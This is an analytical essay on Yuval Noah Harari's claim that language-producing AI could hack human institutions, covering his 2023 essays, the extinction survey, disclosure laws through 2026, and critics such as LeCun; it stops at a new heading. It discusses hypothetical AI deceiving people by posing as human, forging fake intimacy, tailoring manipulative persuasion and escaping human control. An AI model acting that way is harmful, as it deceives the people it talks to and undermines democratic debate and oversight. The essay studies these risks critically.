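# Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation

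## From shared fictions to the New York Times essay of March 2023

Yuval Noah Harari is a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, a history of humankind that had sold more than 13 million copies by 2019. In two essays in the spring of 2023, he argued that AI endangers civilisation through its command of language, which people use to create laws, money, religions and democratic debate. He argued that this danger could arise without robots, conscious machines or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field).

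Half of that argument is older than the AI it concerns. *Sapiens*, published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014, tries to explain how humans cooperate both flexibly and by the million. Bees cooperate in huge numbers but rigidly, and chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only in small groups. Harari argues that human strangers can work together when they believe the same stories. Farnam Street quotes a line from the book saying that you will never get a banana out of a monkey by promising it endless bananas in monkey heaven. People accept offers of that kind all the time. In an interview that Michigan Public (2015) carried, Harari's examples of such stories were nations, money and human rights, none of which, he said, exists objectively. He calls such things shared fictions, or intersubjective reality, but he doesn't mean that they are lies. They have real effects, and they last as long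 as enough people believe in them.

Money is his best example. A baker gives a stranger a loaf in exchange for a banknote. She can't eat the note and has no reason to trust the customer, but she expects the miller to accept it tomorrow, and the miller expects the same of the farmer. Each of them relies on everyone else's confidence. When that confidence goes, as in a hyperinflation, the notes still exist but buy nothing. *Sapiens* describes two principles behind money, which The Victorian Web reproduces: universal convertibility, meaning that money can turn almost anything into almost anything else, and universal trust, which lets people who otherwise wouldn't deal with each other do so. Harari still held this view in 2024, when he called money "the most successful story ever told" in an interview, IMF's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*.

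The baker has other reasons to take the note. The state collects taxes in that currency, and courts enforce debts in it. Harari would reply, fairly, that states and courts are shared fictions too. But then the fictions support each other, and someone with a new story about money has to win acceptance from the tax office as well as the baker.

Scholars have criticised *Sapiens* harshly. The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike dismissed it as "infotainment", as New Politics recounts. The most detailed criticism came in July 2022, when the magazine Current Affairs published *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* by Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist who spent a decade studying how marmosets communicate. She checked the book with colleagues and found errors that she considers too numerous and serious to ignore. Harari describes chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, which live in other parts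 of Africa. He says that apes and monkeys have languages. He cites the Waorani of Ecuador as evidence that people without police are violent, though they have lived in relative peace since the early 1970s. In his next book, *Homo Deus*, published a few years before Covid, he judged that the era when humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics was probably over.

Very little of Narayanan's criticism bears on the argument about AI. That argument needs a fairly modest premise, that institutions exist through what people say and believe, and she does not dispute it. It does not need the grander thesis that stories explain how humans came to dominate the planet. Her correction about monkeys even helps Harari, because she insists that only humans have language proper, a rule-bound system of symbols that refer to the world and to one another. If she is right, a machine that can use such a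 system is a bigger novelty than it would be on Harari's own account. Her criticism does apply to a different idea of his that matters for AI.

### Hacking humans

Harari wrote about "hacking humans" in *Homo Deus* (English edition 2017) and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). In a 2018 conversation that the journalist Nicholas Thompson published as *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, he defined hacking a person as understanding what goes on inside them well enough to predict, and then usually steer, what they will do. An algorithm only has to know you better than you know yourself, which Harari considers a low bar because he thinks most people know themselves badly.

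Harari uses himself as an example. He realised he was gay at 21, and he believes software tracking his eyes as he watched television could have told him at 14. If Coca-Cola had found out first and shown him an advert with a shirtless man, while Pepsi stuck with a girl in a bikini, he would have bought the Coke the next morning and thought he had chosen it freely.

At Stanford in 2019, and again in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he turned the idea into a formula. The Davos version, in Harari's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), goes:

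B × C × D = AHH

B is biological knowledge, above all knowledge of the brain and of how feelings and decisions arise in it. C is enough computing power to run the analysis on millions of people. D is data about the particular person, from medical history and purchases to heart rate. AHH is the ability to hack humans, and Harari hopes it is also the sound the audience makes. Because the factors are multiplied, the result is close to zero if any one of them is. Harari uses this to explain why the Gestapo and the KGB never managed to hack people. They had the will, but they knew too little biology and lacked the computers and the data. Beyond that, the formula is a slogan, since its factors have no units and nobody could calculate a value.

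Harari most feared the collection of data from inside the body. He said at Stanford, in the discussion that Thompson published as *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*, that real hacking begins when machines go beyond search terms and shopping habits and collect data "directly from our hearts and from our brains". In Davos he imagined a North Korean who claps and smiles during the leader's speech while a biometric bracelet reports that he is angry.

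Narayanan objects in Current Affairs that a pounding heart can mean an old enemy, a new lover or a coffee, and no sensor can tell which without knowing the context. She adds, following the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, that faces don't have fixed emotional meanings either. When Harari claimed that even a very stupid AI would have spotted his sexuality, Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who shared the Stanford stage with him, said she wasn't so sure. She also said the all-powerful systems he was assuming were an unknown number of decades away.

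Harari's low bar is a partial answer, because software could beat a confused teenager on one question without being good at reading emotions in general. But in Davos he made a much broader claim, about knowledge of everyone's politics, weaknesses and deepest fears, and neither the bracelet nor the eye-tracking supports it.

### The route changes to language

In 2018 Harari told Thompson that AI got too much attention and biotechnology too little, because you can't hack people without biology. Five years later he made an argument that barely involved biology. Large language models had arrived in the meantime. A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. During training the system predicts the next word or piece of a word billions of times, and after each round an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers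 to make the next predictions slightly better. Developers then train it further to give useful answers, which it still produces one piece at a time. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the best-known of the powerful new models, on 14 March 2023.

A model of this kind doesn't need a bracelet to gather data on people. Its training text includes scripture, statutes, contracts and love letters, from which people make shared fictions, and its users hand over personal data as they chat. The objection about heart rates therefore mostly no longer applies, but there is a new uncertainty about how much fluent text influences people.

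On 24 March, ten days after the release, the New York Times published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), by Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Harris and Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google. He and Harari had met on a trip to Antarctica that the Chilean government organised.

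The essay's central metaphor is that language is the operating system of human culture. An operating system is the base software on which a computer's other programs run, and the three write that myths, laws, gods, money, nations and computer code all come out of language. An AI that masters language is therefore, in their words, seizing "the master key to civilization, from bank vaults to holy sepulchers". They argue that it would not need to implant chips in anyone's brain, as in *The Matrix*, and that if some shooting were necessary, it could get humans to do it by telling them the right story. They add that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the American presidential race.

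The metaphor combines two claims. The first, the old premise from *Sapiens*, is that people make institutions out of language. The second is that skill with language brings the power to change those institutions, which does not follow from the first. A skilled writer can't issue banknotes, because people give authority to certain speakers, such as a central bank or a judge, and ignore others who use the same words. Harari and colleagues try to connect the two claims through the scale of AI's influence and its closeness to people. They ask what happens when a nonhuman intelligence shapes a large share of all stories, images, laws and policies, while exploiting the biases and addictions of the human mind with superhuman efficiency and forming intimate relationships with people. The argument therefore still depends on the earlier idea of hacking humans, now through conversation.

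They cite social media as evidence that this could happen, and describe it as humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity lost. The AI in a news feed is primitive and only picks which posts each user sees, according to what gets the most reaction. They argue that this was enough to polarise societies, damage mental health and unravel democracy, and that by the time everyone knew about the harm, too many institutions depended on the platforms for it to be fixed. Language models are the second contact, and they also create content.

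The essay's inference from the first contact to the second is strong if the first went as it describes. To support that description, it links to two Wall Street Journal reports on what Facebook knew about division and about teenage girls on Instagram, and to an NBC News poll in which 61% of Republicans still doubted that Joe Biden had won fairly in 2020. The reports are evidence that the company knew of harms, and the poll is evidence of a false belief that politicians and television hosts were also spreading. Neither isolates what the ranking algorithm did, so they are weak support for the claim that it "unraveled democracy".

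The three ask for time to upgrade "19th-century institutions" and to learn to master AI before it becomes part of everything. They compare AI companies with drug companies, which can't sell a medicine before safety checks. Harari developed two further points more fully a month later in The Economist: that democracy is a conversation, and that rushing would not help the West against China.

### The aeroplane and the survey

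The essay opens with a different danger. Harari and colleagues ask readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. They then cite a 2022 survey about future risk from AI, in which half of over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more.

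The source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by the research group AI Impacts. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 responded, some only in part. Publishing at these conferences is a decent sign of expertise, but it doesn't put someone "behind" a leading company. More importantly, most of the 738 never saw the question that produced the essay's figure. The survey had three relevant questions. The response counts for these questions and the 2023 results come from a later journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

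| What the question asked about | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effect of machines that outdo humans at every task | 559 | 5% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 51% |

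"Half said 10 percent or more" amounts to a median of 10%, and only the last question, which 162 people answered, had that median. The essay's phrase, extinction "from future A.I. systems", is closer to the wording of the previous question, where the median was 5%. The three may have had the first question in mind, since 48% of those who answered it in 2022 gave at least 10%, but that question mentioned extinction only as an example. Either way, they cited the number of people in the whole survey for a result that came from only some of them.

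The small number of respondents is less of a problem than it looks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a smaller group makes the result noisier but doesn't skew it, as Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a margin of roughly eight percentage points either way. The medians are inconsistent, however, because the one for extinction through loss of control is higher than the one for extinction from AI in general, which includes it. AI Impacts suggests that this reflects either noise or people's habit of finding a specific story more believable than a general one. But in 2023, 51% of 661 answers to the control question again gave a probability of at least 10%, so "about half" has held up for that wording.

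Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round of the survey. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most respondents do any careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts.

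The aeroplane comparison makes the 10% figure seem better grounded than it is. An aircraft engineer's 10% would come from tests and crash records, whereas an AI lab's can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Even so, few passengers would board a plane if its engineers were that uncertain about its safety.

The larger problem is that the survey is about extinction and loss of control, while the rest of the essay is about language and culture. A researcher could give both outcomes a probability of zero and still accept the rest of Harari's argument. Better figures for his purposes came seven months after the essay, when Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers in the 2023 survey how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing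 "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of large-scale public opinion at 79%.

### The pause letter

Harari also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March; a press release on AAP lists him among the main signatories. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The labs were to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. No leading lab had paused by September. More than 30,000 people had signed by then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), which cites hearings in Congress and a tougher draft of the EU's AI law as results.

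The letter and the essay both call for more time, but the letter is about training new models, while the essay is mostly about releasing AI and "entangling" billions of lives with it faster than cultures can absorb it. A pause on the letter's terms would have left GPT-4 on the market, even though GPT-4 had prompted Harari and his co-authors to write about a machine with the master key.

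## The Economist essay of April 2023 and the rules it asked for

On 28 April 2023, five weeks after the New York Times essay, The Economist published Harari's *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He wrote this one alone, left out the extinction survey, and focused on how machines that produce language could change what people believe. That month he also gave a longer version as a talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), which spells out several steps that the essay compresses.

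Harari doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. People make institutions such as money, law, religion and human rights out of language.
2. AI can now produce language at least as well as the average person.
3. Whoever produces the language shapes the institutions.
4. Therefore AI can reshape those institutions or break them.

The first two premises are empirical. Historians can check the first against particular institutions, and it is the modest claim that survives from *Sapiens*. The second was slightly premature in April 2023 but is hard to dispute by late 2026. In the essay Harari asked what would happen "once" AI told stories better than the average human, while in the talk he said it was already passing that level.

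The third premise rests on the metaphor, and it has the same gap as in the New York Times essay. Code with the right permissions changes a computer whether or not anyone believes in it, but skill with language doesn't bring the authority of a judge or a central bank. Harari assumes that AI has got past this obstacle when he calls its skill with language a "hack". AI would have to work through people to do so, and he describes five ways it might.

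### Five ways to change what people believe

Harari told readers to forget about school essays and imagine the 2024 American presidential race with AI tools mass-producing political content, fake news stories and "scriptures for new cults". His model for such a scripture was the "Q drops", the anonymous online messages around which the QAnon conspiracy movement formed. As far as anyone knew, humans had written them all and bots had only helped to spread them. He observed that religions have always claimed a nonhuman source for their holy books, and said that one might soon really have it. But QAnon had enough text without AI, and its followers turned the anonymous posts into a creed by collecting, revering and interpreting them. More text would have given them more to interpret, though it's unclear whether it would have brought in more followers.

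People might also spend hours arguing about abortion or the invasion of Ukraine with a bot they take for a human. They can't change the bot's declared opinions, so their effort is wasted, while the bot learns about them as they talk and can adjust its message. Human propagandists are just as hard to persuade, but a campaign has to pay each one, and none can hold a million tailored conversations at once.

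Harari uses Blake Lemoine as his example of fake intimacy, a person's attachment to an AI that feels nothing in return. In June 2022 Lemoine, a Google engineer, announced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient, and he lost his job over it. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but he is interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk a lucrative career for a chatbot, and he asks what else AI could induce people to do. He expects AI systems to compete for intimacy as social media companies competed for attention, and he considers intimacy the most efficient weapon in politics.

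Lemoine is only one man, and nobody had given LaMDA the goal of making him go public. His case is evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that someone could use that attachment to steer them. It also casts doubt on Harari's proposal to require AI to disclose that it is AI, because Lemoine knew he was talking to software.

Even without intimacy, people may come to rely on a single AI adviser, which Harari calls an oracle. They would have little reason to search the web, read a newspaper or look at an advertisement if they could just ask it. In the talk he added that whoever controls the oracles will become extremely powerful. This is the most ordinary of the dangers he describes and probably the easiest to believe. It requires no deception, and power goes to the people who own a main source of information, as it once did to newspaper owners.

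Harari's largest claim is that AI could become a source of new culture, including stories, melodies, laws and religions. Printing presses and radios only spread human ideas, whereas AI can write a new book. He expects AI to imitate human work at first and then move further from it each year, until people who have always lived inside the dreams of other humans are "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence". He calls this the end of human history, meaning the end of the part dominated by humans. The forecast is hard to test because he gives no date beyond "the coming decades" and because a new idea becomes culture only when people adopt it.

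None of Harari's five mechanisms requires an AI to be conscious or able to move around the physical world. He said in the talk that science fiction usually assumes an AI must achieve both before it becomes dangerous. But a user can love a chatbot that has no feelings, and can consult an oracle that cannot move. Asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at practically any mental task, Harari answered that civilisation could be in danger without it, since the very primitive AI of social media had already caused chaos.

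He is right about consciousness. Superintelligence is more complicated, because he also imagined an AI that exploits human weaknesses "with superhuman efficiency", which would be a narrow superhuman skill. Trapping humanity in an illusion would take much more than flooding an election with propaganda, which requires only average writing at a very low price.

Harari illustrates that trap with three old images. René Descartes imagined a malicious demon that created everything he saw and heard. Plato described prisoners, chained in front of a cave wall, who mistake the shadows on it for reality. Hindu and Buddhist sages taught that people live in Maya, a world of illusions, and will kill and die for its fictions. The images add to the mechanisms the ideas that the illusion could be complete and that nobody inside it would notice. But Descartes's demon controls every sensation and Plato's prisoners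 have nothing else to look at, whereas people who read AI text also encounter other people's words and deal with rent, illness and neighbours. Maya fits the argument even less well, because on that view humans were trapped long before computers. Harari half agrees, since he regards nations and money as fictions, so his objection must be that AI, rather than humans, would now create the illusion.

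### From writing stories to controlling belief

An AI that can write stories is several steps away from controlling what people believe. Someone has to get the story to people who already have more stories than they can take in, and those people have to believe it and keep believing it once they encounter the facts. Harari names Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who created little real value but told stories extremely well. They fooled investors for years, until Madoff's clients and Bankman-Fried's customers asked for their money back and outsiders checked whether Holmes's blood tests worked.

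Harari overlooks that an institution changes only when enough people believe the *same* story. He fears messages that AI tailors to each person's character and history, but such messages could persuade a million people of a million different things. They would be better suited to destroying trust in a currency or a church than to founding one. He also expects AI to fight AI on behalf of rival politicians and sellers, who would not act as a single deceiver. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI could "break" institutions much better than the claim that it could "reshape" them. The main exception is AI as an oracle, since one company's model may give similar answers to hundreds of millions of users.

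### Democracy as a conversation

AI would only have to break things for the political part of the argument to hold. Harari writes that "democracy is a conversation" and that conversations rely on language. In the talk he contrasted this with dictatorship, where one person dictates and nobody has to discuss anything. If AI makes it impossible for citizens to talk meaningfully with one another, a democracy loses its way of deciding what to do, while a dictatorship loses much less.

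The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that democracy is so fragile. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he calls the informed consent of the governed an ideal that large societies probably can't reach. He argues that parties, the press, interest groups and bureaucracies make up for what voters don't know, and that much of public life still happens in person. This weakens Harari's claim that a corrupted online conversation would by itself destroy democracy, but doesn't refute it, because journalists and officials also have to find out what the public thinks, and they increasingly look online.

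Harari anticipated the objection that slowing down would give ruthless authoritarian regimes the advantage. He replied that unregulated AI would instead help autocrats, because it would create social chaos, which they can contain more easily than open societies can. In the talk, he added that democracies make rules through conversation, so if they wait to regulate AI until it has wrecked that conversation, only authoritarian regulation will be left.

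That is a good argument for acting early, but people who raise the objection mostly worry about military and economic power, where a calm, well-regulated democracy could still fall behind. Harari's distinction between research and release is a better answer. He wanted governments to ban the release of further revolutionary tools until developers had made them safe, but explicitly allowed research to continue. A democracy could then keep its lead in research while the public waited. The difficulty is that companies count on sales to pay for research.

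### The two rules

Harari's model for pre-release testing was the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. He wanted an equivalent for new technology and said "we need it yesterday". The Sociable reported that in July 2023, at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, he compared an unreleased AI to a dangerous virus in a laboratory, where there is "a margin of safety".

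Harari's comparison with drugs fits some harms better than the ones he was writing about. In a drug trial, researchers give the medicine to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. They could run a similar test of how well a model manipulates volunteers. But they couldn't give half a country an AI adviser for ten years to see what happens to its newspapers, so a regulator would have to approve AI without knowing the effects Harari fears most.

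The first regulation Harari would choose was a legal duty for AI to disclose that it is AI. If he can't tell whether he is talking to a human, he wrote, "that's the end of democracy". In the discussion after the talk, he said the EU or the United States could adopt the rule without waiting for any dictatorship. He also thought it avoided the quarrels over online censorship, because freedom of expression is a human right and bots don't have it. This overlooks that the party or company running the bot may well have that right. Still, requiring bots to be identified as machines restricts speech much less than banning what they may say.

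By the summer Harari was calling for criminal penalties. He said in Geneva that it had become possible to create billions of fake people, and that they would do to trust in society what fake money threatens to do to the financial system. He proposed 20 years in jail for anyone who fakes people, or who allows fake people on a platform without effective countermeasures, according to *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023). He would punish passing a bot off as a person but keep making bots legal, because an AI doctor could be extremely helpful if patients know it is an AI. In September he again urged governments to deny bots free speech and stop AI from masquerading as human, and he guessed that humans had "five, 10, 30" years left in control (Fortune, 2023).

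The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used the same comparison with money in The Atlantic on 16 May 2023. He called counterfeit people the most dangerous artifacts in human history and wanted the law to ban creating them as well as passing them on, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces. For offenders he wanted the harshest punishment that morality allows, short of death, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*

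Unlike Harari, Dennett also offered an explanation of why people treat chatbots as persons. He argued that people naturally adopt the "intentional stance" towards anything that talks sensibly, treating it as a person with beliefs and desires, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist. If he was right, Lemoine's behaviour is less surprising, and telling people they are talking to a machine may not stop them from treating it as a person. That is a reason to prefer Dennett's stricter ban. The ban would have a serious drawback, though, as it might also cover the helpful AI doctor, depending on how lawmakers defined a counterfeit person.

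Schliesser questions the comparison both men rely on. He argues that counterfeit money mainly harmed rulers, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay salaries, and that penalties fell once parliaments took over. He also worries that fear of deception could lead to a surveillance society. A platform that must keep out fake people has to check who is real. One method available in 2023 was the iris scan offered by Worldcoin, a venture co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

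### What became of the rules by December 2026

The disclosure rule is now law in the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people are told they are dealing with AI by the start of their first interaction. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. For systems already on the market in August, that duty began only on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

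The gaps are largest in political text. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters such as politics or health must label it, unless a human has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign whose staff read and approve every AI-written article can leave the label off. The Act also exempts people who use AI privately, for instance to make deepfakes and share them on social media. Article 50 applies to those who supply or use AI systems, whereas Harari wanted to jail the people who run the platforms.

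American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on them, all requiring providers to disclose that the user is talking to AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's goes furthest, and will require providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age. Most of the twelve laws cover only bots that seem human and sustain a relationship over time, so a bot that argues about abortion with strangers would usually fall outside them.

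On 28 October 2026, New York enacted a law that goes beyond disclosure. From 1 January 2027, a companion chatbot there may not suggest to anyone under 18 that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law also forbids flattery. Of these measures, it comes closest to addressing Harari's worry about fake intimacy, though only for minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are vague, which leaves it unclear when ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behaviour.

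Pre-release testing has made much less progress, and in the United States it still depends on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed that by 31 December each company would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, with no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies choose their own auditors, who have no legal power to stop a release if they find a problem, whereas a drug company can't choose its regulator, which can keep a drug off the market.

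The EU comes somewhat closer. Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce rules that require developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "harmful manipulation" among those risks. But developers don't need a regulator's approval before they release a model.

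### Whether a label weakens a message

Lawmakers have thus mostly adopted the rule Harari put first. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it would protect anyone from persuasion. In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in its favour, and rate their support again. Few people had firm views on the policies, which included paying college athletes and importing medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author.

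The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made almost no difference. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by 1.04 points less than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, even though almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. On these figures, adding an AI label to an unlabelled message might reduce its effect by up to about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth. Older participants were an exception, responding about 3 points less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

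Other experiments have had different results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, the label made very little difference when the AI had tailored the message to the reader's personality. If that second result holds up, labels will be least effective against the tailored messages that Harari fears most.

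But Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages with sound, evidence-based arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. Harari's rule was about conversations, where a label would let people stop wasting time on a bot and show them how many of the speakers are human. Shared fictions, such as the value of the baker's banknote, depend on what people think others believe. A thousand bots posing as citizens would distort that impression even if none of them ever won an argument. The study didn't test this effect, because each participant read only one message and never had to judge the size of a crowd.

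## Critics' replies and the evidence since 2023

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on AI, reacted to Harari's warnings in opposite ways. Bengio largely agreed. At a public discussion with Harari in Montreal on 24 May 2023, he warned that propagandists could use language models to run "personalized trolls" that argue people into voting a certain way, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, debated Harari in the French magazine Le Point the same month and has continued to argue against such fears.

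### The printing press

LeCun's favourite comparison for AI is printing. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he credits cheap books with the Enlightenment, science and democracy. He also blames them for 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, because people who read the Bible for themselves found that it might not mean what their priests had told them. He doubts that anyone today would call printing a bad invention overall. As a warning, he cites the Ottoman Empire, which he says banned printing in Arabic for two centuries, partly to protect a powerful guild of calligraphers.

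Harari answered in Montreal that societies need time. Building reasonably good industrial societies took many generations, he said, and the failed experiments included Nazism and Soviet communism, which killed millions. He thinks good societies with AI are possible too, but that humanity wouldn't survive another failure on that scale. He also rejects comparing AI to the printing press, since a press can't make decisions or come up with ideas.

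Harari and his critics disagree less about history than it seems. He fears disasters like two centuries of religious war, and the people who now judge that printing was worth it didn't live through those wars. But the analogy alone isn't enough to support his claim that there would be no second chance, because humanity survived the failures he lists. The claim would make sense for an AI that escapes human control, but it's harder to see why a country couldn't recover from a few bad decades of public debate.

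LeCun also expects people's own AI assistants to protect them. He told Fridman that if Vladimir Putin built an AI to talk every American into voting his way, it would never reach them, because each person's assistant would be at least as smart and would treat its messages as spam.

An assistant that decides which arguments reach its owner is, however, very close to what Harari calls an oracle. LeCun shares Harari's fear of oracles but disagrees about the remedy. He told Fridman that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is "a much bigger danger than everything else". In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that a handful of American and Chinese companies could end up controlling what everyone learns about the world.

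LeCun's solution is open AI that anyone can download and adapt, so that people can choose among many assistants as they choose among newspapers. He is promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared model. Each would keep its own data and exchange only parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. He calls restricting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism" and compares it to restricting the printing press.

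LeCun's plan has a weakness. He said in the same speech that people will just use the best system available, so the variety he wants depends on open models beating closed ones. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that the journalist Steven Levy, interviewing him at the VivaTech fair in 2026, pointed out that Chinese labs had replaced Meta as the leaders in open models. Fridman raised a different problem, that voters on the left and right might each pick a model that suits them and grow further apart. LeCun replied that all models could share a minimum set of safeguards that everyone agrees on. Those safeguards might keep the models from being toxic, but they wouldn't get users to talk to one another, which Harari thinks democracy depends on.

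Harari's proposal for testing before release is also harder to apply to open models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, whereas a regulator can order a company to withdraw a chatbot.

### Whether the state is the greater danger

The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on the website Econlib in May 2023, took Harari's fear seriously but rejected his remedy. Lemieux described two races, one to build something like intelligence and one to educate people well enough that swindlers and tyrants can't fool them. He worried that the first was going faster. But he thought it was a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from robots "instead of unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". He thought the risk would be much lower if AI stayed free and many people and institutions shared it.

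Harari argued in Montreal that authoritarian regimes would indeed be bad regulators because they believe themselves infallible, whereas democracies have checks and balances to notice and correct mistakes. These safeguards help only if the regulating government stays democratic, and Lemieux's main worry is that it may not.

The effects of regulation depend largely on the specific rule. Neither a duty to label bots nor a safety test gives a government an AI to use against anyone. But Harari also suggested in Montreal that people should have to sign up for social media by going to a physical building and signing a piece of paper. That would make a million fake accounts very expensive, but it would also lead towards the surveillance society that Schliesser warned about.

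### Whether more text means more believers

In a comment on Lemieux's article, a reader called MarkW made the simpler objection that "Attention is scarce, not text." Millions of people already write political content for free. Lemieux replied that people tend to believe what they come across often, and asked him to imagine 100 million bots arguing that QAnon speaks the truth. MarkW asked where all those bots would find readers.

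Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, made the scholarly version of this argument a few months later. Falsehoods were already abundant, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them. A small, very active group consumed most of them, and its members stood out for their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not for having greater access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories are equally easy to find in different countries, but more people believe them where there is more corruption. On this view, demand limits how much misinformation people consume. AI makes false stories easier to write, which was never hard, but does not make it easier to get them in front of people.

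The three researchers apply similar reasoning to the quality of misinformation. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would hardly notice if fringe falsehoods became slicker, and reliable journalists can use AI as well. Because reliable content is so much more common, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content to give misinformation the advantage. They concede that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. Simon and Altay later argued in *Generative AI and elections* that fears about AI's effect on elections were also overblown.

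This is a convincing reply to Harari's picture of an election flooded with machine-written propaganda. LeCun told TIME in 2023 (*Yann LeCun*) that open models had been available for years without anybody using them for disinformation on a massive scale. It is a weaker reply to the rest of Harari's essay. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier consider the mechanism Harari cared about most, that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them falsehoods, but they set it aside as "entirely speculative".

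Their argument also assumes that a persuader has to find an audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now open a chatbot every week and ask it questions, some of them about politics. The company that runs the chatbot therefore no longer has to find an audience. Everyone else still does, though campaigns have found a partial workaround. The same paper cites reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Those reports are evidence that people are trying this method, but they don't establish that it works.

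### How far a conversation moves people

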